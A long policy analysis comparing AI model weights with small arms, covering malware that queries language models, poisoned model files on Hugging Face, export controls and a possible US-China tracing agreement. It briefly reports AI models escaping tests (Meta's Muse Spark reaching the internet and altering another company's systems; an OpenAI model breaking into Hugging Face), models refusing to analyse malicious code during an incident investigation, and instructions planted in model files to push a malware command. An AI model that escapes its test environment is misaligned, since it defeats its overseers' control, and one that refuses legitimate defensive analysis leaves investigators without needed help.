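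Identifying the model did not identify the attacker, because anyone with internet access could use Qwen. SSSCIP links the attack with "moderate confidence" to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russian intelligence. CERT-UA gave no reason for this judgement, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025). Nothing published suggests that the judgement was based even partly on the choice of model. MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attacks, attributes the malware to APT28 without mentioning the level of confidence.

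### Two cases from 2026

*The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026), published by Talos in September 2026, analyzes malware that chooses its own next steps without instructions from an operator. The program, CLOSEDQUORUM, queries DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google's Gemini, and can carry on if one of them is unavailable, according to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026). Talos had the program itself, so it presumably did not have to guess the models from their output. Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026) reports that no one has confirmed its use in an attack. If someone does use it in one, up to four companies may each have part of the record.

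In the other case, the model files themselves carried malware. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models. In the main campaign, called Mir2k, the attacker hid a program at the end of the model files for taking over Windows computers. The attacker later changed the models' chat instructions so that the models would print the command to unpack the program.

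Investigators of this attack have the exact files and the accounts that published them, which is much more than they usually get. But the account names may not be real names. The five models were downloaded 2,428 times, but there may be fewer victims, since one person can download a file several times and never run it.

### Where the chain of holders breaks

A successful gun trace follows records from each holder to the next. For a published model, the chain runs from the developer to the hosting site to whoever downloaded the file, and usually stops there. People who download a model can pass it on by memory stick or post it on another site without telling anyone.

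Even a complete list of downloads would rarely solve a case, because nothing in a seized file shows which download it came from. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote about it.

A download log is much more useful for a rare file. If an attacker used an uncensored derivative that only 200 people had downloaded, police could realistically check the list. But they would need to identify that exact derivative, and tests based on queries or text usually identify only the model family.

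### What logs could restore

Several kinds of company may have records that connect a model to a user:

- A hosting site may know which account or internet address downloaded a file, and when.
- A company that runs open models for customers may know which account sent each request, and may have kept the text.
- A cloud company knows who paid for a rented computer, though not necessarily which model ran on it.
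- An email provider or social network may know which account sent a message and where its user logged in.

In the LAMEHUG case, the second kind would probably help most. The victims' networks may have recorded when the malware contacted Hugging Face. If the company had kept logs, it could look for requests to the same Qwen model at those times with the same prompts. Such requests normally carry an access key tied to an account, and the account might lead to an email address, a payment or a login location. Searching for the same prompts could also reveal other victims of the same attackers.

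This would restore a chain of records, but the chain could still end with the wrong person. If the attackers had stolen the access key, the trace would lead to its rightful owner, just as a trace of a stolen pistol leads to the person it was stolen from. The trace would also fail if the company had already deleted the logs or was in a country that would not share them.

The attackers could also have avoided Hugging Face's logs by running Qwen on their own machine. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 32 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on one good graphics card. Without those logs, investigators would have had to trace the emails and the servers that controlled the malware. According to SSSCIP, the emails came from a hacked account and the servers were legitimate machines that the attackers had broken into, so both led first to other victims.

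## Do transfer controls reach weights that anyone can download?

When a government licenses an arms export, it first decides whether a particular buyer should have the weapons. When a developer publishes model weights, the government has no particular buyer to assess, and nobody can stop later transfers. Governments can still control some of what people need to obtain or run a model, such as hosting sites and chips.

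### What the Arms Trade Treaty requires

Suppose a government that has joined *The Arms Trade Treaty* (2013) receives an application to export 5,000 rifles to another country's police. Article 6 requires the government to refuse if the export would violate a UN arms embargo or another binding Security Council measure, if it would violate another international agreement the state has joined, or if the government knows that the police would use the rifles for genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes such as attacks on civilians.

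A government that only suspects such crimes has to weigh the risk under Article 7. It must assess whether the rifles would undermine peace and security, and whether somebody could use them for serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, terrorism or organised crime. It must also take into account the risk of serious violence against women and children. The two governments can agree on measures to reduce these risks. If an "overriding risk" remains, the exporting government must refuse. The treaty doesn't define "overriding", so governments could reach different decisions on the same evidence.

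Article 11 requires the exporting state to assess the risk of diversion, meaning that the rifles end up in the wrong hands. The state may ask for more documents, examine the companies involved or refuse the licence, but it does not have to refuse even when the risk is high. A state that later discovers a diversion must act on it, for example by warning other countries.

Under Article 12, the state must keep records of its export licences or actual exports for at least ten years. The treaty encourages the state to record the quantity, value, model and end user, but does not mention serial numbers. Such a record could show that 5,000 rifles went to the police, but not that a rifle seized years later was one of them.

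Each state enforces all this through its own laws, and no international body can overrule a licence.

### Who has joined, and who reports

Membership of the Arms Trade Treaty is growing slowly. *Taking Stock of the Arms Trade Treaty* (2021), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, counted 110 members in June 2021, and there are now 118. *Status of Participation* (Solmirano, 2026) reports that 93 per cent of European states belong, compared with 81 per cent in the Americas and 23 per cent in Asia. Thirty-three of the 50 largest arms exporters are members.

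China joined the Arms Trade Treaty in 2020, but Russia has never signed it. The United States signed in 2013 but told the UN in 2019 that it did not intend to ratify.

Members must report their arms exports and imports every year. Nijs shows that 87 per cent of the reports due for 2015 have arrived, but only 61 per cent of those due for 2025. Some governments report years late, so these figures overstate the decline. By the first annual conference after each reporting year, 72 per cent of reports had arrived for 2015 and between 54 and 64 per cent for later years. The rise in secrecy is clearer. Of the reports submitted, governments withheld 8 per cent from the public for 2015 and 30 per cent for 2025, so the public can read only about 49 of the 115 reports due for 2025.

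There is little evidence on whether the treaty has changed what states export. SIPRI (2021) reviewed its first six years and credited it with more transparency, more cooperation between exporting and importing countries, and new funds to help states apply it. None of these measures refused licences or diverted guns. The treaty's effect would be hard to isolate, since many early members may already have had strict export laws. Alwishewa thinks that export restraint and transparency have declined in the 2020s as political divisions have grown. She also points out that states have different obligations for arms they sell and arms they give away as military aid.

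Small Arms Survey's *Annual Report 2025* concludes that many of the countries outside the treaty made "deliberate and informed decisions" to stay out, based on whether they thought it suited their security needs and worked in practice. Supporters often assume instead that these countries need more information about it. Downes (2025), the Survey's director, gave examples from Asia and the Pacific in a speech to the treaty's members, *Remarks for Panel 1 on Universalization*. Some governments there think the treaty favours exporters and neglects issues such as brokering and maritime security. Others fear it would hold back their own arms industries, or doubt its worth when its members keep exporting to well-known war zones.

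Most of these objections would also apply to a treaty on AI models. A country that hopes to build its own AI industry would have the same reason to stay out, and a country that only uses other people's models might see little benefit in joining.

### The American rule that exempted published weights

An Article 7 assessment depends on who will receive the export. If a developer publishes weights, the recipients can include any embargoed government or criminal group with internet access, so the assessment has to cover the worst of them. The developer can't agree on safeguards with people it doesn't know, and it has no further deliveries to withhold if they misuse the model.

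The United States avoided this problem in its first attempt to control weights. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for exporting advanced chips and the weights of some closed models. According to the law firm King & Spalding, it left out open-weight models and any closed model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. It would also have covered weights that a company produced abroad if the company used chips based on American technology.

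The rule also had an equivalent of the treaty's article on diversion. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* describes guidance for American cloud companies that train a model for the US subsidiary of a foreign company. Before handing over the weights, the cloud companies were to look for signs of possible diversion.

Because of the exemption, a developer that would have needed a licence to send its best weights to one company in a restricted country could have published them for the whole world without one. The legal reason was that American export controls generally do not apply to technology that has already been published. The rule relied on most companies' reluctance to give away their most valuable product, and did nothing to stop a developer that wanted to publish.

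The Commerce Department never enforced the rule. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it, and formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the new rule also deletes the export category for model weights. The American control list therefore no longer has a separate entry for weights, open or closed.

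### The June 2026 directive

Between those two dates, the government briefly controlled two models by letter. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, its two most capable models at the time. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026), the government was worried about a possible "jailbreak", a way to get round the models' safeguards against helping hackers.

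Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it had to switch off both models worldwide to exclude all foreigners. An arms exporter rarely has this problem, because it sells to a limited number of buyers and can examine their papers before shipping.

The legal basis was uncertain. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had long treated offering software for download abroad as an export, but had not treated foreigners' use of software on an American server as one. Anthropic's customers used the models on its servers and never received the weights. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent rules on when to use it.

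The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) takes the reversal as a sign that such a restriction is hard to sustain while similar models are available elsewhere. That may be true, but the government did get the safeguards, so the episode could equally be an example of a short ban that forced a company to improve its product.

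The order took effect almost at once because Anthropic held the only authorised copies of the models and could turn them off and later back on. The same order could not have recalled weights that had already been published.

### The White House testing framework

In June, President Trump also signed an executive order that allows the government to examine certain AI models up to 30 days before their release. On 4 August, the White House showed the leading companies a framework for these tests but did not intend to publish it. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) cites people familiar with the framework, who said that it covers closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. Submission is voluntary. American open-weight models are exempt at first, although the government may review them if their capabilities increase sharply. It does not seem to have announced any review of them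 since.

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) believes that the exemption includes Chinese open models and attributes it partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a group of smaller technology companies to prevent restrictions on Chinese models. MacCarthy agrees with the companies that a general ban would be a terrible idea, but disagrees that open models should be exempt from testing.

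MacCarthy's best example is Meta's Muse Spark. During a security test, the closed version 1.1 got onto the internet because of a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. In August, Meta was planning to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in testing the newer version less thoroughly just because Meta plans to release its weights.

An evaluator can remove an open model's safeguards before testing it, to find out what a malicious user could do with the model. Some people argue that testing open models is pointless because users can strip out the safeguards within minutes, but this kind of test doesn't rely on the safeguards staying in place. The result is most useful before publication, when the developer can still decide not to publish.

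### The decision to publish

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work only at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is a stage that many people have to pass through and a few organisations control. For weights, the obvious candidates are the developer's decision to publish, the sites that host the files, the cloud companies that rent out computers, and the supply of chips.

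The decision to publish is the strongest of these, because one refusal keeps the model from everyone. It also happens at a definite time. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Someone could still have stopped the release during those eleven days.

But no American official could have done so. Hedlin notes that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese, and an American licence requirement would not normally bind their developers. Webster (2026) explains in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that China's government could stop them but has not decided how to balance openness against control.

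American developers might challenge a licence requirement on free-speech grounds. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless. Exporters of rifles have no such defence. The closest parallel in small arms is the design file for a 3D-printed gun, which, like model weights, is both a set of instructions and a means of making something dangerous.

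### Hosting sites

After publication, most people get a model from a hosting site. MacCarthy wants the United States to ban open models that fail a safety assessment and says such a ban could reach Hugging Face and the big cloud companies.

A site that received such an order could find exact copies by their hashes and many altered copies by comparing their weights. It could then remove them and refuse new ones. This would not affect files on people's own machines or on sites in countries that ignored the ban.

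The usual objection is that a ban would stop only the law-abiding. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who says that weights spread around the world within minutes and that bad actors abroad would download them. MacCarthy compares this with the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. He replies that governments have banned guns anyway and have improved public safety by doing so. He thinks a ban would make dangerous models as unattractive to ordinary companies as anything else on the dark web.

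The comparison with guns supports his argument less than he suggests. A smuggler who sells a gun no longer has it, so seizures and arrests reduce the supply and raise the price. With model weights, one person who has a copy can supply everyone else for almost nothing. Child abuse images, another of his examples, are a closer parallel. Laws have not eliminated these images, but they keep them off mainstream sites and allow police to prosecute people who have them.

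How well a hosting ban works therefore depends on whom it is meant to stop. A state-backed hacking group needs only one copy and will find it. A teenager looking for a tool to harass someone, or a small-time fraudster, may give up if the first page of search results has no working download, and a company with lawyers will almost certainly comply with the ban.

### Does restriction push users out of sight?

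A ban could also make tracing harder. If people move from Hugging Face to file-sharing networks, investigators lose the download logs, model cards and account names, which are already weak evidence.

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the June directive had an effect of this kind. The Chinese company Z.ai released its open model GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as free of borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. Chinese open models handled less than 2 per cent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 per cent of usage among its top models in 2026.

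Little of this can be a result of the directive. The two developers could not have trained new models in response so quickly, so at most they changed the timing or the advertising. The growth on OpenRouter began long before June, and most of its users compare prices. Low prices and better Chinese models would explain the growth just as well.

The history of other technologies supports the general argument better. William Reinsch, who once ran American export controls, writes that strict controls on products such as night-vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption encouraged buyers to go elsewhere and other countries to develop their own. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he adds that loose controls also fail, because the goods reach China and Russia one way or another. He sees no clearly better policy. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable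 and Mythos defy traditional export control*, finds that controls on software and data have historically worked far less well than controls on physical goods.

People who switch from a closed American model to an open Chinese one become harder to observe, though they are not hiding and most are doing nothing wrong. Anthropic can see what its customers ask and can close an account, but outsiders cannot see what a company does with a model on its own computers. Restricting closed models may therefore deprive investigators of more information than restricting open ones.

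### Cloud companies

The largest open models do not fit on an ordinary computer. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, so it needs at least seven data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Most people who want to run such a model have to rent the chips or pay a company to run it for them. That company can refuse customers, keep logs and filter the model's outputs. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that governments have largely neglected how export controls apply to outputs.

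Until recently, American export law barely covered rented computing. The Commerce Department advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export rules, according to Wiley. A Chinese company could rent a chip in Malaysia that export restrictions kept it from buying.

The rule of 19 November 2026 narrows this gap. A company now needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to supply a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A data centre that starts supplying such customers after receiving its chips needs a licence at that point. Data centres that already have such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days or face future export restrictions. The Arms Trade Treaty is weaker on changes after export, since it only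 encourages an exporter to reconsider a licence when new facts emerge.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". To calculate a chip's score, engineers multiply the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operand. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

The threshold is therefore equivalent to about 760 of these chips. A server with eight H100s, enough to run the trillion-weight model, is about 1 per cent of that. The limit applies to a whole data centre or a group of linked ones, so many small Chinese customers together might exceed it. But the rule is clearly aimed at companies that train models or run them on a large scale, and it does not apply to a fraudster in London who rents one server.

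A government that wanted to reach people who have downloaded the weights would have to make cloud companies verify their customers and look for misuse. Even then, the companies would not see the smaller models that people run at home. Quantization and distillation also keep reducing the hardware a given ability requires.

### Chips

Chips are the most like guns of the four, because they are physical objects that companies can count, number and inspect. The new rule requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion, a term also used in the arms trade. It makes an exception for American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements.

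Chip controls are also the main test of Khawam's claim that export controls can work if applied at the right chokepoint. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts that control at any single point will work. It cites gaps in enforcement, a grey market outgrowing regulators' capacity to contain it, and developers who have learned to do more with fewer chips. It instead recommends several layers of control, including limits on the computing power available for training and on access to running models.

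Graylin and Rosenwasser go further and call the chip controls a cautionary tale, because the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of restrictions. But the gap might have narrowed faster without the restrictions, so this does not show that they failed. An analysis in Just Security concedes that controls may gain time, but argues that they are unlikely to succeed once open releases have spread an innovation around the world.

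Khawam claims only that some chokepoints can work. These objections do not really refute that, but they suggest that the benefit of chokepoints is temporary. Chip controls may delay the next powerful open model, and governments could use the delay to repair vulnerable software or prepare other defences.

### Is computing power like ammunition?

If nobody can recover model weights once they are released, governments might try to control the computers needed to run them, just as they might control the ammunition that rifles need when the rifles themselves can't be recovered.

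Ammunition shows why this is attractive. Guns last for decades, but people have to keep replacing cartridges. Downes reports that when researchers examined spent ammunition from crime scenes in the Caribbean and the European Union, much of it was less than a year old. This pointed to recent diversion, and governments could use the findings when deciding on new export licences.

States have nevertheless controlled ammunition less strictly than guns. They left it out of the Tracing Instrument in 2005. The Arms Trade Treaty requires them to apply its prohibitions and risk assessment to ammunition exports, but its articles on diversion and record-keeping cover only the weapons.

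Computing power would be easier to control than ammunition in some ways. Nobody can stockpile rented computing time the way an armed group can store cartridges for years, and a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time. Only a few factories in the world can make advanced chips, whereas people can reload cartridges in a garage.

The comparison with ammunition fits rented computing time much better than chips. A cartridge fires once, but a chip works for years and can run any number of models, so its owner does not need to be resupplied. Chips also have far more lawful uses than cartridges. The Commerce Department had to exempt the systems that recommend products and videos, which run on the same hardware as chatbots.

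The biggest difference is in how much a criminal needs. A language model does roughly two operations per weight for each token it produces. A model with 32 billion weights, the size that the LAMEHUG malware used, therefore needs about 64 billion operations per token. A million tokens, enough for some 5,000 phishing emails of 200 tokens each, take

64 × 10⁹ × 10⁶ = 6.4 × 10¹⁶ operations.

One good graphics card can do this within a day. Training a model at the threshold in the abandoned 2025 rule takes 10²⁶ operations, about 1.6 billion times as many. Even a hacking campaign that used a billion tokens would need less than a millionth of the operations used in that training.

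Limits on computing power can therefore affect who trains the next model and who can run thousands of copies of a large one, but they would not stop a fraudster from running last year's model on a gaming computer.

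## Could the United States and China agree to trace models?

The leading closed models are American and most of the capable open-weight ones are Chinese, so an agreement on tracing would need to include at least these two countries. In 2026 their governments agreed to discuss AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. Neither appears to have proposed a counterpart to the Tracing Instrument, so any account of what one might contain rests on analogy with that instrument.

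### What each government would promise

Adapted to two countries and to model weights, the main terms of the Tracing Instrument might look like this:

| Promise | What a government would do | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Reference fingerprints | Help to maintain a shared list of hashes and fingerprints for well-known models | Only the weights, for published models; inspection, for closed ones |
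| Contact point | Name an office that receives requests | Neither weights nor inspection |
| Answers | Obtain records from its companies and pass on what it finds | Company records, which the other side could fully check only by inspection |
| Refusal | Explain why it will not answer, for example on grounds of national security | Neither weights nor inspection |

An American official can download a Chinese open-weight model and calculate its fingerprint without asking anyone in China, so a shared list would reveal little new information. Its main use would be to settle in advance which method both governments accept and what score counts as a match. In the dispute over Huawei's Pangu, the accusers chose the method themselves, and nobody had agreed what a score of 0.927 meant.

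Closed models would be harder to include in an agreement. A developer could calculate a fingerprint privately and share only a few numbers, but the other government could not confirm that they came from the real weights without inspecting those weights, which neither government is likely to allow. A first agreement could leave closed models out, but it would then be less useful if someone stole a closed model's weights and published them.

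Suppose American police seize a criminal gang's server and find an altered Chinese model on it. They can identify the model's family without China's help. If they find the same altered file on a Chinese hosting site, they could ask the Chinese contact point who uploaded it. The Chinese authorities might well be able to find out, because Webster notes that people in China go through several layers of identity checks to get online. The American police would have to trust the answer at first, though they could check it against other evidence, such as payments.

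China would also send requests to the United States. Many people download Chinese models from Hugging Face, which American authorities can reach more easily than Chinese authorities can. Chinese police investigating a fraud might need Hugging Face's download records, so China has a practical reason to want an arrangement that works in both directions.

The right to refuse would exclude some of the most serious cases. If the person who altered the model worked for an intelligence service, the government would cite national security and the trace would end. The arrangement would work best against ordinary criminals, whom both governments usually want to catch.

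### What China wants

At a conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness". Webster thinks it is wrong to read this as support for open weights whatever the risk. The line came from the first of four "views" on AI development, and the second was about awareness of risk and keeping AI secure and controllable. Xi ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. Chinese planners had used the phrase since 2017, before today's language models existed.

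Open models have served China well so far. According to Webster, they have shown that China was less far behind than people thought, put its technology into products around the world and helped start-ups attract investors and staff. They also undercut expensive American models. And if a company lacks the chips to both serve all its users and train its next model, it loses less by letting people run the current one themselves.

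Webster infers that Chinese officials did not see the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk, since they could have stopped it but didn't. He doubts that fear of dissidents will change their minds, because the state already watches the domestic internet closely and the most capable models can require hardware worth millions of dollars. He finds it more plausible that hacking against Chinese interests will eventually change their minds.

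The same threat could make tracing attractive to China. If someone abroad altered a Chinese model and used it against a Chinese bank, China's filing system would not help, because it covers only services offered to the public in mainland China. Fingerprints can also show how much foreign companies rely on Chinese models, as with the Nemotron models that NVIDIA built on Qwen.

China would also have reasons for suspicion. Before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators predicted that the United States would tighten controls on Chinese AI development, according to Asia Times (2026). A government that expects this will hesitate to hand over records that might be used to justify sanctions.

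### What the United States wants

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has called Chinese models "dangerous" and said that attackers use them in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He told Congress in September that Chinese firms distil American closed models, and that the United States needs more open models to compete (Revell, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*, 2026). Anthropic has accused the makers of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 of distilling Claude.

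Tracing could help with the cyberattacks, at least when investigators recover the model or find the service that ran it. It would help much less with distillation, which leaves no evidence in the weights. An American company's logs may show that a group of accounts asked its model an enormous number of questions. Investigators would probably need a Chinese developer's training records to prove that it trained a particular model on the answers. The developer would resist giving these records to a competitor's government, and the Chinese government could refuse on grounds of confidentiality.

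Washington wants competitive open models, which limits what it could accept in an agreement. Chinese developers made seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August, all of them open-weight, according to Hall (2026), in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*. If American developers had to register everyone who downloaded a model and Chinese developers did not, users would have one more reason to choose Chinese models. Calculating reference fingerprints from files that are already public would impose no such burden.

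American companies also depend on Chinese models, despite the official alarm about them. In summer 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hall reports that Hugging Face first tried commercial American models for its investigation, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead. The intruder was a closed American model, so a register of open-weight models would not have helped to identify it.

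### What Trump and Xi agreed

American and Chinese officials discussed AI as part of their regular trade talks for the first time in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the results. The seventh item sets up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. No item on the Chinese list mentions open weights, distillation or tracing.

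According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House described the dialogue and the channel in almost the same words, but called the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis*.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs but cited analysts who thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. Analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) thought substantial cooperation was unlikely anytime soon. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, said both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which makes it hard for them to act aggressively together.

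On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests could help both governments decide which models to trace. But a week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

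Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. Xi called for coordination on AI security risks, while Trump opposed global rules that could stifle the technology. China's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

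The incident channel lets each government choose what to reveal about its own country's models when it sends an alert. The channel could grow into a contact point for tracing, but each government would then have to promise to answer the other's questions, perhaps about one of its own citizens.

The sixth item on China's list may be a better precedent. It records that American and Chinese drug enforcement agencies recently solved several cases together, involving new drugs and the chemicals used to make them, and arrested dozens of suspects in the two countries. Such chemicals often have lawful uses, as models do, so investigators need to know where they left lawful trade. The cooperation suggests that the two governments can exchange information about individual crimes while they disagree over tariffs and chips. Cooperating on drugs is easier, though, because both countries already punish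 the same conduct and neither considers drug chemicals one of its most important industries.

The dispute over distillation is mostly about intellectual property, so it fits more naturally into the trade talks than police inquiries about who altered a file. If the same officials handle both, one side may withhold answers to those inquiries to win concessions on tariffs.

### What states accepted for small arms

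Governments accepted the Tracing Instrument because its commitments were limited and it did not let foreign inspectors search their records. More recent meetings suggest that governments can sustain such an arrangement, but that unrelated disputes can disrupt it. The review conference of June 2024 ended with an outcome document, which is annexed to the conference report (United Nations, 2024). IANSA's *Highlights from the Fourth Review Conference on the UN Programme of Action* (2026) groups the main commitments by theme, including diversion, ammunition, marking and tracing, and gender.

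The conference also created the expert group on plastic, modular and 3D-printed guns, which meets for only two or three days each in 2026 and 2028, according to UN Transcripts' *Programme of Action on Small Arms and Light Weapons* (2026). Governments evidently found it easier to let experts study new kinds of guns than to agree right away on how to mark them.

About 140 states attended the next meeting, in June 2026. Iran objected to the first decision, the choice of an Australian chair, but did not block it and asked the UN to record its dissociation. Pax Christi International described the atmosphere as otherwise mostly constructive until the final session. Iran and the United States then both objected to "gendered language" in one paragraph. Iran also thought some wording on maritime issues undermined its authority in its own waters, and the United States dissociated itself from several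 paragraphs, including one on the exploitation of natural resources. When Pax Christi International wrote its account, delegates still had no revised draft, and the disagreements appeared unresolved.

The 2024 document covered gender as well as guns, but two years later the subject of gender delayed the text. The change of government in Washington is a likely reason. None of the objections that Pax Christi International reports concerned marks, records or tracing requests. In October, however, the United States cast the only vote against the General Assembly committee's resolution on the illicit trade in small arms.

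A deal between only the United States and China would be easier in some ways. Their negotiators would not need the consent of Iran or any other country, and they could leave out every subject except tracing. But when a state in a large group dissociates itself from a paragraph, the others can carry on without it. If either the United States or China did that in a two-country deal, the other would have no partner left for tracing.

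The Tracing Instrument also suggests that a first agreement would have to be modest. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the June meeting that consensus on small arms had survived while other disarmament talks were deadlocked. She called for compulsory digital tracing of all newly made weapons, with tamper-resistant marks and records updated in real time, which goes far beyond what governments promised in 2005. Governments have not accepted real-time records for rifles in the 21 years since then, so the United States and China are unlikely to start with them for AI models.

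### Would tracing be easier to agree than limits on release?

The main argument for starting with tracing is that neither side would have to give up much, since developers in both countries could go on publishing whatever they like. A limit on releasing powerful open models would require China to give up some of the influence and business that these models bring, and the Trump administration to accept the kind of rule it has said it opposes. In September, Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times.

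The United States and China could verify a limit on releasing models more easily than an agreement to trace them. If a Chinese company published a prohibited model, American officials could download and test it the same day. Under a tracing agreement, China could reply that it had no record of an account, and the United States would often be unable to tell whether that was true. A limit on release would be harder to sign, however, because the two countries would first have to agree on which abilities are too dangerous.

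Limits would also help keep capable models from malicious actors. Tracing begins only after someone has misused a model, and even a successful trace does not remove any copies. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, tells Hall that restricting American developers is unlikely to keep similar capabilities from malicious actors elsewhere once models are freely available. A joint limit would partly address his concern because it would also cover the Chinese developers who publish most of the capable open-weight models.

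These are reasons to start with tracing if the aim is to get the two governments used to working together, but they do not show that tracing would prevent much harm.

### A tool for accusations?

Critics could reasonably suspect that the United States would use tracing mostly to accuse Chinese companies of copying. Distillation is already one of its main complaints, and a shared system for comparing models would give it another place to raise it. The evidence would often be ambiguous. For example, the resemblance between Kimi K3's writing and Claude's might reflect distillation but doesn't prove it. China could make accusations too, for instance that an American company had used Qwen's weights without credit.

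But companies already make such accusations without any agreement. A shared method with published error rates might help, because it would let an innocent developer show that unrelated models often reach the same score. Huawei could have used such a standard in 2025, when its public response was little more than a denial.

The two governments could also leave distillation out of the agreement, as the negotiators of the 2005 Tracing Instrument left out ammunition. Each request would have to describe a specific crime, such as an attack on a hospital, and a similarity score alone would not be enough. Disputes about copying would stay in the trade talks. This would make the agreement less attractive to Washington, but Chinese officials would have much less reason to treat every request as an attack on their industry.

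It would be harder to reach people who don't want to cooperate. Companies that publish models under their own names are already easy to identify, and they are rarely the ones who misuse them. A criminal who removes a model's safeguards has no reason to record the change or tell anyone. Copies of a published model also have no serial numbers. Under the Tracing Instrument, guns can be traced without smugglers' cooperation because most smugglers depend on guns from licensed factories, which record the serial numbers.

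The promise to answer requests would therefore matter mainly for hosting sites and cloud companies, which may have records of uploads, downloads and customers. Even for those records, an agreement between two countries would not be enough for long. Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July, mostly in the Global South. If a company in one of those countries hosted Chinese models, neither the United States nor China could promise the other the company's download records.
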